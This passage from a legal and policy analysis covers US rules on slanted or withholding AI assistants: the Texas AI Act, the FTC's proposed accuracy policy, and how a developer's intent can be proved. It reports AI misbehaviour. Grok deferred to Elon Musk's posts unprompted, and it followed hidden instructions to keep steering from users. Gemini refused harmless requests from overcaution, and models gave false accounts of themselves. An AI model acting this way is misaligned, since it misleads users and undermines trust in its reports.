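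Hickok's other objection concerns contracts that agencies had already signed. OMB told agencies to amend these "to the extent practicable" before using an option to extend them. Most large developers had federal contracts by then. xAI, for example, had agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency. A coalition that included Hickok's organisation warned OMB that Grok had generated text doubting the Holocaust's death toll and repeating the claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Hickok reports that the administration went on expanding its use of Grok.

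Under the truth-seeking principle, false statements about the Holocaust count against a model whatever its developer intended. Difficulty in proving xAI's intentions therefore does not explain why the administration had not acted on Grok's answers as of March 2026. OMB's memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB's director extends it.

### The Texas Act

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, lets the state penalise companies directly. It applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. Its definition of an AI system is broad enough to include any AI assistant.

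The main prohibitions on private companies concern purpose. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the "sole intent" of restricting someone's rights under the US Constitution;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class.

The Act also provides that a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate intent to discriminate. Suppose a Texas letting agency's assistant answers 90% of questions about flats in English and 60% of the same questions in Spanish. That gap alone would not prove a breach, but a system prompt telling the assistant to discourage Hispanic applicants very likely would. The phrase "by itself" means the gap could still be some evidence of intent, as the spam figures were in the Gmail case.

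None of the prohibitions mentions political viewpoint. The Act's definition of a protected class includes a "belief" that state or federal civil rights law protects, which covers religion but would cover a political opinion only if some civil rights law did. The prohibition on restricting constitutional rights does little for a user with a political complaint, because the Constitution's free speech guarantee restrains governments, not private companies. A developer with any other motive could also deny that restricting rights was its "sole" intent. Texas forbids large social networks to remove posts because of their viewpoint, but this Act has no equivalent for assistants, so a company may deliberately have its assistant hide the evidence against rent control without breaching the Act.

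The first draft of the legislation, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, was very different. Its definition of "algorithmic discrimination" included unlawful differential treatment "or impact", as did the law that Colorado has since repealed. Developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such discrimination. Deployers would also have had to assess each system twice a year, and to notify the attorney general and affected consumers within ten days of discovering discrimination. The draft classed political opinions as a "sensitive personal attribute", but did not list them among the protected traits in its definition of algorithmic discrimination.

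The signed Act covers some assistants that the draft left out. The draft's duties of care applied to systems that contribute to important decisions, such as those about jobs or housing. The draft generally exempted technology that only answers questions in ordinary language, if the provider's policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The signed Act has no such exemption, but a developer breaches its discrimination rule only if it intends to discriminate.

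Only the Texas attorney general can sue under the Act, though licensing agencies may impose some sanctions. Users can complain through a website, and a complaint allows the attorney general to demand general descriptions of the system's purpose, training data, inputs and outputs, along with its performance measures, known limitations and safeguards. A company is unlikely to reveal a discriminatory plan in these descriptions, so any proof of intent would probably have to come from other documents, which the attorney general can request if they are "reasonably necessary" to the investigation.

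A company then has 60 days to correct the violation, document the correction and change its policies. If it does, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not, and up to $40,000 a day for one that continues. The company has a defence if somebody else used its system in a prohibited way. It also has one if it discovered the violation through its own testing or feedback from others, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

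The testing defence suits unintended effects better than intended ones, since a company seldom needs a test to find out what it intended. It might help where one employee acted without the others' knowledge. The Act also presumes that a defendant used "reasonable care", although none of its prohibitions requires such care. Both provisions would fit the first draft better. The testing defence still has a practical use, because it gives companies a reason to look for disparities.

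### The FTC's theory of a broken promise

Texas passed its Act while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) recounts that the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. That December, President Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

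The FTC responded on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline. Its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) is a proposal that was open for public comment until 31 July. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as proposed at the end of August. The statement sets out how the FTC reads Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices. Adopting it would not create a new offence, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation in each case.

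According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC holds that AI companies have told the public, "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems are designed to achieve the objectives that users state or expect, faithfully and accurately. In the FTC's view, consumers therefore reasonably expect a system to aim for the truth when they ask a factual question.

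A company may break that promise, and so deceive consumers, if it steers the system towards an objective that users did not request and would not expect. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what the developer regards as "historical injustices". The theory also seems to cover the rent control case, even if every sentence in the answer is true, because the user asked for information and the developer aimed to persuade.

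Hallucinations, the falsehoods that models produce by mistake, do not break the promise. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC attributes them to technological and resource limits, not design decisions. A company can still deceive people by misstating how often hallucinations happen.

The FTC also does not expect every answer to put accuracy first. In a passage of the proposal quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*, it accepts that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against brevity and clarity, and that they may ask for something "intentionally inaccurate", for example for entertainment.

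A company that wants to pursue another objective can tell its users, but according to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, it would have to do so repeatedly, clearly and conspicuously. A line in the terms of service may not be enough, and later advertising about the assistant's accuracy could undo a good disclosure. This is stricter than Executive Order 14319, under which a judgment only has to be "readily accessible". A developer that published its system prompt on a help page might satisfy the order and still deceive consumers in the FTC's view.

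The proposal would affect developers and the businesses that build on their models. Arnold & Porter gives the example of a firm that fine-tunes a leading model (trains it further) for its own customers. The firm could face an investigation over behaviour it does not fully control.

### How this differs from ordinary deception law

In an ordinary deception case, the FTC asks whether a representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning it could affect the consumer's choices. The agency does not have to show that the company meant to mislead or, as Free Press (2026) notes, that any particular consumer was actually deceived. A firm that sincerely but wrongly advertises its assistant as accurate can be liable.

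The proposal keeps this test but makes intention relevant through what the company is taken to have promised. A hallucination would break a promise of correct answers, but the promise the FTC treats as implied is about what the system is designed to aim for, and an honest mistake does not show a different aim. The FTC would therefore have to prove that a company deliberately steered its model, but not that it wanted to deceive anyone. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it steered its model to obey a state law.

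Free Press objects to the distinction between design decisions and hallucinations. The distinction is hard to defend from the user's side, since a false figure is equally misleading whatever its cause. Developers also make choices that affect how often their models hallucinate, including how much to spend on reducing errors and whether to reward a model for admitting ignorance. The FTC could reply that consumers already know chatbots make mistakes, and many companies warn them, but few would expect a chatbot to have a hidden political aim.

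Proof of a hidden aim would probably come from the company's own records. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* recommends that companies consider whether their documents identify competing objectives and record decisions about steering. Good records would help the FTC prove its case against a dishonest company, though they would also help an honest company explain itself.

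Moriarty, a former adviser to the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, doubts that the implied promise fits the agency's precedent. In *International Harvester* (1984), a case about tractors that could spray hot fuel, FTC staff argued that selling a product implies that it is reasonably safe. The commissioners rejected this deception theory because they thought treating pure omissions as deceptive would expand the concept "virtually without limits". They dealt with the danger as an unfair practice instead.

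An unfairness claim would have been closer to an effect standard. The FTC has to show that a practice causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The injury from reading a slanted answer about rent control is hard to measure, and Moriarty suspects that this is why the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, avoided an unfairness claim. The FTC can distinguish *International Harvester* by pointing to the express claims in AI companies' advertising. That argument is strong against a company that advertises objectivity but weaker against one that doesn't.

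If implied promises do count, they extend well beyond politics. Moriarty points out that users might also expect an assistant to recommend products without favouring paying partners, to keep their data reasonably secure, and to use only training data that its developer obtained lawfully. An assistant that secretly favoured an advertiser's hotels would steer its answers just as a politically slanted one does. The advertising case might be easier to prove, because the company would have to explain a contract and a payment.

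Moriarty also stresses that the theory applies to claims about AI models, not to the models' own statements. On this reading, the FTC cannot sue merely because it dislikes a progressive answer. A company may make an openly progressive or conservative chatbot, as long as it does not suggest otherwise.

### Comments for and against the proposal

The case for the proposal rests on how much people now depend on AI assistants. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, points to their use for financial and legal guidance, education and medical decisions. FDD regards the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because these systems increasingly stand between Americans and information. The argument is strongest for slants that users cannot detect.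 A patient who asks about a treatment can't see which studies an assistant has left out, and competition between assistants gives little protection against faults that users don't notice.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC that state AI laws can raise free speech problems, but it rejects the FTC's remedy and urges restraint in the use of Section 5. It worries that federal regulators would end up deciding what makes a model "accurate".

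Other commenters object on free speech grounds. The ACLU (2026) argues that some uses of AI are protected speech or editorial activity. The digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) also rely on the First Amendment. A company could argue that the FTC, like Texas in *Moody v. NetChoice*, wants to change the balance of opinion in private speech. The FTC (2026) announced the proposal by inviting comments on "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends", and its chairman linked the final policy to a goal of President Trump's.

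Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to answer that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer is convincing if a company advertises "no political bias" and then trains a bias into its product. It is less convincing if the company never mentioned bias and the FTC infers a promise of neutrality from the nature of the product. The FTC would then be penalising the company for not disclosing a slant, and the company could avoid the penalty only by describing its product in terms that satisfy the FTC. Companies would probably call that compelled speech. The FTC could reply that governments often require sellers to disclose facts about a product, though "this assistant is ideological" is more disputable than a list of ingredients.

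Vague terms make the speech problem worse. Arnold & Porter lists "accuracy", "objectivity", "ideological objectives" and "best output" among the terms the industry is likely to call unclear. IAPP observes that an accurate model could be one that faithfully reflects its training data, even if the data are skewed, or one whose training data reflect reality. A developer that corrects skewed data improves accuracy in the second sense but might be distorting the output in the first.

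Public Knowledge and its co-signatories link vagueness to jawboning, the pressure officials put on private speakers without a formal order. A company that doesn't know what the FTC would call ideological may change its assistant to suit the current commissioners. The FTC would presumably reply that judges have long applied the reasonable-consumer standard to new products. But a company may settle or change course long before a judge hears the case, and the FTC no longer has commissioners from the opposing party who could object publicly.

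Critics can also point out that FTC chairman Ferguson dissented when the agency referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. He wrote that applying Section 5 in that complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether his reasons were specific to it. Three states had sued Snap around the same time over claims that My AI was safe for children, and Moriarty finds it hard to reconcile opposing a case of that kind with supporting the new proposal.

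The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations asked the FTC to withdraw the statement. Civil rights groups have a stake in how the FTC defines distortion. Suppose a developer finds that its recruitment assistant gives lower ratings to applicants from historically Black colleges, and adjusts it. If the old ratings reflected prejudice in the training data, the adjustment makes the assistant more accurate. But if the FTC decided that the developer was pursuing demographic balance instead, it could call the same adjustment undisclosed steering. The engineers' reasons would matter, and they might well have wanted both accuracy and demographic balance.

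### The claim to override state law

The FTC also contends that Section 5 can override, or preempt, state AI laws. The FTC Act does not expressly do this, so the agency relies on an implied conflict between the Act, which forbids companies to deceive consumers, and any state law that requires them to. Colorado is its main example. The FTC argues that even the state's new, narrower statute may hold developers liable for discrimination by their customers, and so push them to alter what their models produce.

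A state law can conflict with federal law because a company cannot obey both, or because the state law is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve. Moriarty argues that the FTC cannot show the first kind of conflict, because the FTC itself says a company can avoid deception through disclosure. A developer could comply with Colorado's law and tell its users that it had done so. That leaves the obstacle argument, which later court decisions have narrowed and which Ferguson, when he was Virginia's solicitor general, called "an incoherent doctrine".

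The FTC could reply, as Arnold & Porter suggests, that laws like Colorado's make hidden distortion more likely because developers may alter outputs in ways that are hard to explain fully to users. That is a reason to expect more violations of Section 5, but a weak reason to preempt the state law, which doesn't punish anyone for disclosing such changes. Under the proposal, state law is preempted only "to the extent it conflicts" with a federal regulatory scheme.

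The outcome may depend on how much a developer would have to disclose. Arnold & Porter says it is unclear whether a company could just state that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including laws against discrimination. If that were enough, a one-sentence on-screen notice would remove most of the conflict. Few companies could provide an account of every adjustment that users would read, and the obstacle argument would be stronger if the FTC required one.

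## How a developer's intention can be proved

The federal buying rules, the Texas Act and the FTC's proposal all depend partly on what a developer meant to do. Outsiders seldom see a company decide what its assistant will withhold, so an investigator has to reconstruct the decision from documents and circumstances. The investigator must first know which state of mind the rule requires and whose state of mind counts.

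### Degrees of fault

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for American criminal statutes, ranks four states of mind, and civil courts use similar ideas but separate them less strictly. Suppose a developer's filter against medical misinformation also blocks accurate answers about abortion pills.

| Degree | The developer's state of mind | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It wanted the result | Staff add the pills' names to the filter to keep users from learning about them |
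| Knowledge | It was practically certain of the result | Tests show that the filter blocks most accurate answers about the pills, and the developer launches it unchanged |
| Recklessness | It knew of a serious, unjustified risk and ignored it | An engineer warns that the filter probably blocks these answers, and a manager launches it without checking |
| Negligence | It should have noticed the risk and did not | Nobody thinks of abortion pills, though a careful developer would have tested common medical questions |

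The user gets the same refusal in all four cases. A developer that tested carefully and still missed the problem is not at fault in any of these senses, though its filter could still fail an effect standard.

Legal tests differ most in how they treat knowledge. Under *Feeney*, foreseen harm does not count as intended, but tort law, which covers private injuries, is stricter. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, quote the standard summary of American tort law, which treats people who know that a result is substantially certain as if they had wanted it. In the tort sense, then, Anthropic intended its biology classifier to block harmless questions, though it might still have a good enough reason for doing so.

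### Whose state of mind counts

An employer is generally responsible for what an employee does in the course of the job, even against orders, if the employee was at least partly trying to serve the employer. Employers are less often responsible for what independent contractors do, and many of the raters who score a model's answers are contractors.

Suppose some raters oppose abortion and mark down every answer that explains how to get one. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor sets out to get someone fired, even if another manager makes the final decision. The Court left open whether a co-worker's bias would count the same way, and a rater has less authority than a supervisor. One rater among hundreds may not change the model. If the company's written instructions told raters to mark down such answers, the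 raters' own opinions would hardly matter, because the purpose would be the company's.

Courts can combine employees' knowledge more easily than their intentions. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury combine the knowledge of several bank employees, each of whom knew part of the facts. A developer's intention is harder to prove this way if one engineer chose the training data, a colleague designed the scoring, and neither wanted the slant that resulted.

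Several companies may also share the work. Ayres and Balkin describe one firm that trains a base model, another that fine-tunes it and a third that offers it to the public, and they would make each firm's duty depend on its role. A bank that deploys a model without noticing its slant has no purpose to withhold anything. If the developer's documentation disclosed the slant, the bank at least has reason to know of it. If the bank wrote the restriction into its own system prompt, the purpose to withhold is the bank's.

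A model can also learn an objective that nobody chose. In July 2025 Willison reported that Grok 4, when users asked for its opinion on subjects like the war in Gaza, sometimes searched X for Elon Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it looked for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". If this is right, Grok deferred to Musk although nobody at xAI had asked it to.

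Legal scholars disagree about how the law should treat such behaviour. Ayres and Balkin think that today's AI programs do not have intentions the way humans do. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point to experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in goals and formed strategies, and propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They would not make the system a legal person but, according to the law firm Jones Walker, would attribute its conduct to people or institutions such as developers, deployers and users. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call AI agents a new type of actor and want developers to design them to obey the law.

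An objective that an assistant learned in training is good evidence of what the assistant will do, but weak evidence of what its developer wanted. It becomes evidence of fault if the developer discovers it and does not correct it. xAI responded by adding a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI, which counts against a purpose to promote Musk's views in that instance.

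### What each stage of design leaves behind

The stages of building an assistant leave different kinds of record.

- Published behaviour guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, state what the company says it wants. Unpublished drafts and staff comments may explain why it wanted it.
- Rater instructions are close to direct evidence of purpose. An instruction to prefer answers that "avoid controversy" suggests caution, while one to mark down answers that criticise a named politician is hard to explain innocently.
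- Reward design covers the scoring that training tries to maximise. An investigator can read the code, and can also feed pairs of answers to the reward model (the program that predicts raters' marks) to see which it prefers. The scores do not show why anyone wanted them.
- System prompts are the easiest to interpret because staff write them in plain language.
- Source blocklists name the websites an assistant must not use. The reason recorded beside an entry matters more than the entry itself, since a developer may block a site for malware or for its politics.
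- Change logs record who altered what, when, and with whose approval.

Investigators can also use change logs to run experiments. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, using system prompts from different times. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025) quotes the finding that, by 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues. The dated prompts let the reporters connect shifts in the answers to particular edits, which they could not have done from the answers alone.

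A forbidden instruction in a published prompt is strong evidence of intent, but its absence proves little because the published record may be incomplete. After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July 2025, xAI blamed instructions that included one to be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison could not find that text in the history of the prompts xAI had published. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that researchers who studied Grok's recommendations in nearly 500 elections also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some requests.

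Access to these records depends on who is asking. Users can sometimes get an assistant to reveal its system prompt, though it may invent one. OMB's memo M-26-04 lets federal agencies ask sellers for system prompts and training details. Regulators such as the FTC and the Texas attorney general can issue formal demands, and Congress can use subpoenas. In March 2024 the House Judiciary Committee (2024) demanded records of how Google's parent company, Alphabet, had created, trained and deployed its Gemini model. It relied on an existing subpoena from an investigation into whether the government had pressed technology companies to censor speech.

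In an American lawsuit, a claimant usually gets the company's internal records only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. A claimant who needs the rater instructions to prove intent may therefore lose before seeing them.

Public system prompts offer one way around this. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images of Asato that Grok generated. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), Asato's lawyers rely on a system prompt that they say placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and instructed Grok to "assume good intent". GDN Online adds that Grok's prompts also instructed it not to help users who were clearly trying to commit crimes. Provided the quotations are accurate, they would support a finding of recklessness if xAI also knew how users were likely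 to use that freedom, but they would not show that xAI wanted anyone to make these images.

### The Arlington Heights checklist

When no document states a forbidden purpose, American courts infer it from circumstances. They usually follow the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A non-profit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes in a Chicago suburb that had 64,000 residents, 27 of them Black. The site was zoned for single-family houses, and the village board voted six to one against rezoning it. An appeals court ruled against the village because of the refusal's "ultimate effect".

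The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It required proof that a discriminatory purpose was "a motivating factor", though not necessarily the only or main one, and gave a non-exhaustive list of the kinds of evidence that could prove this. Courts also use the list for claims of intentional discrimination under civil rights statutes, and an auditor can use it to examine an AI assistant.

| Evidence | What an auditor would look for |
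|---|---|
| Unequal impact | Refusals or omissions that fall mainly on one group or side |
| Historical background | Earlier filtering by the same company with a similar slant |
| Sequence of events | A new restriction soon after an answer that embarrassed the company or its owner |
| Departure from procedure | A change that skipped the usual review or testing |
| Departure from substance | A filter that contradicts the company's own published guidelines |
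| Statements at the time | Messages, minutes and comments in the change log |
| Testimony | Sworn answers from the people who made the change |

The village won on these factors. Its refusal arguably fell more heavily on minorities, but the village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, followed its usual procedures, and applied its policy on apartment blocks fairly consistently. The minutes showed that board members had talked almost entirely about zoning. The housing developer's best procedural argument was that nobody had consulted the village planner, but it had not proved that the village normally did so.

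If the developer had proved that race was a motivating factor, the village could still have won by showing that it would have made the same decision anyway. An AI company could make a similar defence with dated records showing, for example, that it had planned a filter for security reasons before anyone raised a political reason for it.

### Grok and Gemini

In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Musk was then working for President Trump's administration. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, thinking it would help. Babuschkin also said that Musk had not been involved and that the company reversed the change as soon as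 users pointed it out.

The text is direct evidence of purpose, because it selects sources by what they say about two named people. The employee may have had a good motive, such as keeping Grok's answers polite, but still meant to exclude those sources. It is harder to decide whether the purpose was also xAI's. Under *Arlington Heights*, a departure from normal procedure suggests that a public body had something to hide, but the missing approval at xAI suggests that the company never made the decision. Babuschkin's explanation that the employee was trying to help would still make xAI more likely to be legally responsible, because employers answer for employees who are trying to serve them. On the public evidence, the employee acted with purpose, and the company's own fault was probably negligence in letting one person edit a live prompt unchecked.

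On 14 May 2025, Grok's replies to X users began to mention a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when the users had asked about something else. An investigator would prove the intention behind this insertion in the same way as the intention behind an omission. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to "provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, it also did not disclose exactly how the model had been changed. Grok's replies stated that it had been instructed to accept the claim as real, but this is weak evidence because models often generate false accounts of themselves.

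By xAI's own account, someone acted deliberately. Musk had publicly made similar claims about South Africa, so he or a senior colleague may have wanted the change, or an employee may have guessed that he would like it. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

The history also bears on the company's fault. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* discusses the May incident alongside the one in February. After February, xAI knew that an employee could alter what Grok told the public without permission, and ignoring that risk would have been reckless. But xAI said the May change got around its code review, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, so some check was in place. Whether xAI was reckless or only negligent depends on how good that check was and whether the company had strengthened it since February.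 The change log and review records would show this. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts, but it has published neither of those records in full.

The evidence of Musk's own purpose is stronger for a change later that year. WUSF (2025) reports that Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and that Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a concern Musk has often raised. A decision-maker's statement followed at once by the promised result is the kind of evidence the *Arlington Heights* factors single out. An instruction from the same month told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and added, "No need to repeat this to the user." Wanting to hide an instruction from users does not prove that its purpose was forbidden, but it would matter to the FTC, whose theory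 concerns hidden steering.

Google's case is different because the company admitted a purpose but denied intending the result. In February 2024, users who asked Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943 received images of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where that made no sense. He said the model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. According to Raghavan, Google had not wanted Gemini to produce inaccurate historical images or refuse to depict any group.

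Google therefore varied the race of the people in its images on purpose. An auditor whose rule forbids changing answers by race could find a violation on that evidence alone. For the false history and the refusals, the public evidence supports a finding of negligence, since a few test requests about the past would have exposed the problem. The New York Sun's *After a Campaign Against DEI, Trump Administration and Allies Turn Their Attention* describes how ChatGPT's success pressed Google to ease its caution and catch up, and a hurried launch is a plausible cause of poor testing. If a Google employee had warned about historical images before the launch, the fault would be recklessness. Google has not published the tuning instructions or the test results, so outsiders must rely mainly on Raghavan's account. Executive Order 14319 later cited an image model that changed the race or sex of popes,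 Founding Fathers and Vikings as an example of ideology distorting AI, without considering whether anyone had intended those pictures.

### Is intention the right thing to look for?

Ayres and Balkin think the law should mostly stop looking for intention when an AI program causes harm. They start from the many laws that require intention. A public figure who sues for libel, for example, must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A chatbot that invents a list of crimes does not know or disregard anything, so a law that requires that state of mind might leave no one liable.

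Courts have faced this problem before, because companies do not have minds either. Ayres and Balkin describe two solutions. A court can treat an actor as if it had intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or the court can ignore actual intentions and compare the actor's conduct with a reasonable person's. They would use both for AI. They would require the people who design and run a program to take reasonable care, even where a human speaker would be liable only for recklessness or worse.

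The law sometimes protects people who cause harm without meaning to. One reason is that people who fear liability for honest mistakes will keep quiet, which is why the Supreme Court requires proof of a culpable state of mind before a state can punish someone for threats. Ayres and Balkin answer that a program has no liberty to lose and cannot be frightened into silence.

The argument that a program does not fear liability is weaker for withholding than for libel, because its developer does fear liability and can respond by making the program say less. Ayres and Balkin would require developers to detect and filter out potentially harmful material. A developer could meet that duty most easily by having its assistant refuse every question about a living person's criminal record. A duty of care would suit information filtering only if it also covered the harm of refusing too much, as the EU's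 Digital Services Act does.

A negligence standard also requires someone to decide what was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on harm by autonomous agents, expects developers to argue that they could not have predicted a harm because it came about in a novel or obscure way. It objects that accepting this argument would misplace responsibility. A filter's developer usually need not foresee the exact cause of a harm. It can expect a broad medical classifier to block some sound medical answers.

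*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), by Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein, argues that discrimination can be easier to detect in algorithms than in people, which is a reason to keep looking for the human choices behind them. A manager who rejects a job applicant may hide the reason or not know it, and nobody can rerun the interview with a different applicant. An investigator can rerun an algorithm, changing one detail at a time. Its builders also had to choose which outcome to predict, which facts the algorithm could use and which examples to train it on. If the law makes them keep the data and code, an investigator can examine each choice, retrain the algorithm with a different choice and measure how the results change.

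Like Ayres and Balkin, Kleinberg and co-authors are not inclined to blame the machine. They call the humans who build algorithms the algorithms' "Achilles' heel". The two groups disagree mainly about how much an investigator can learn about those humans. Kleinberg and co-authors are more optimistic, but their approach works best for a hiring algorithm that gives each applicant one score. An assistant is harder to test because it writes open-ended text after several rounds of training, and retraining one to test a single choice could cost millions of dollars. A system prompt comes closest to their ideal because an investigator can delete one sentence and ask the same questions again, much as the *New York Times* did with Grok's old prompts. That test only shows what the sentence does. The investigator still has to infer its purpose from its wording, its history or its author.

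### The incentive not to know

An intent standard can penalise a company for testing its own product. Suppose two developers run identical filters that block accurate answers about abortion pills. One tests its filter, writes a memo about the problem and postpones the repair because of the cost. The other never tests. Under a rule that counts knowledge as fault, only the developer that tested is liable. Even under a rule that requires purpose, the memo may be a claimant's best evidence. Companies can respond by testing less, as Venable expects some lenders to do, by discussing results aloud instead of in writing, or by having lawyers commission the tests so that the results may be confidential.

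American law partly addresses this problem through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. This would cover a manager who cancelled a test for fear of the result, but not a developer that never thought of testing.

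Ayres and Balkin's duty to test thoroughly closes that gap, because a developer that skips the tests is at fault for skipping them, but the rule then no longer depends on intention. A legislature that wants to keep an intent standard can instead protect developers that test. Since 1996, federal law has let lenders keep the results of some voluntary fair-lending tests confidential if they act to correct the problems they find. The testing defence in Texas's AI law works similarly, though under either law a company might design an easy test to earn the protection.

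Lawmakers can also require companies to keep such records. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest services to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. In American lawsuits, a company that expects to be sued must preserve relevant records. If the company destroyed electronic records to keep them from the other side, a judge can let the jury assume they were unfavourable, but this rule does not cover records that were never made.

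A company with an innocent explanation has reason to keep records. Arlington Heights won partly because its zoning map, minutes and earlier decisions all predated the lawsuit and supported the same explanation. Google could support Raghavan's account of Gemini in the same way, by publishing the tuning instructions and the tests. Companies may still prefer to keep few records, because most complaints about an assistant's answers never get far enough for anyone to be able to demand the records.

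## What counts as a neutral answer

A change log may show that a developer altered its assistant for a political reason, but an investigator also needs a baseline to compare the altered answers with. Under an intent standard, the baseline is what the developer departed from. An auditor applying an effect standard measures how far the assistant's answers are from it.

Whether an assistant counts as neutral can depend on the baseline. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions about the death penalty, giving the case for abolition in 80 answers and the case for keeping the penalty in 50. If neutral means mentioning both cases equally often, the assistant is off by 30 points. If rival assistants average 85 and 40, their gap is 45 points, and this assistant looks fairer. If its previous version gave each case in 60 answers, someone has changed the assistant, and an investigator looking for intent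 would start with that change.

### Whether a model has a neutral default

The simplest baseline would be the model before anyone interfered with it. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen's criticism of the FTC's proposal on hidden steering, argues that no such model exists. Developers choose the documents a model learns from, and a model trained only to predict text reproduces the documents' mixture of opinions and errors.

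Later training on raters' preferences does not make the model neutral either, however carefully the developer chooses the raters. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote an article by David Rozado and Philip Tetlock (2026), who observe that even a representative group of raters tends to reproduce the norms and biases of its society and time.

ZwillGen asked three assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All of them put Franklin Roosevelt first and included Martin Luther King. ChatGPT's third name was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. The assistants differed more in the additional names they offered. ChatGPT and Claude mentioned Ronald Reagan, but Gemini did not. Claude mentioned Rosa Parks and Gemini mentioned Eleanor Roosevelt, but all ten of ChatGPT's names were men. A critic could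 call ChatGPT's list biased against women or Gemini's biased against Reagan, and there is no correct list to settle either complaint. This was one question put to three assistants, and asking again might have produced other names.

Rival assistants are not a neutral standard either. Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) reports on research finding that models tend to adopt the outlook of the companies and countries that build them. The political centre is no better as a standard, because it differs between countries. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test in which six models wrote about 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics. All the models except Grok usually landed near the middle of the Swedish parties. American studies usually place leading models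 on the left, so a similar answer may be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States. The blog post *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* also questions whether a perfectly central score would show neutrality or a bias towards centrism.

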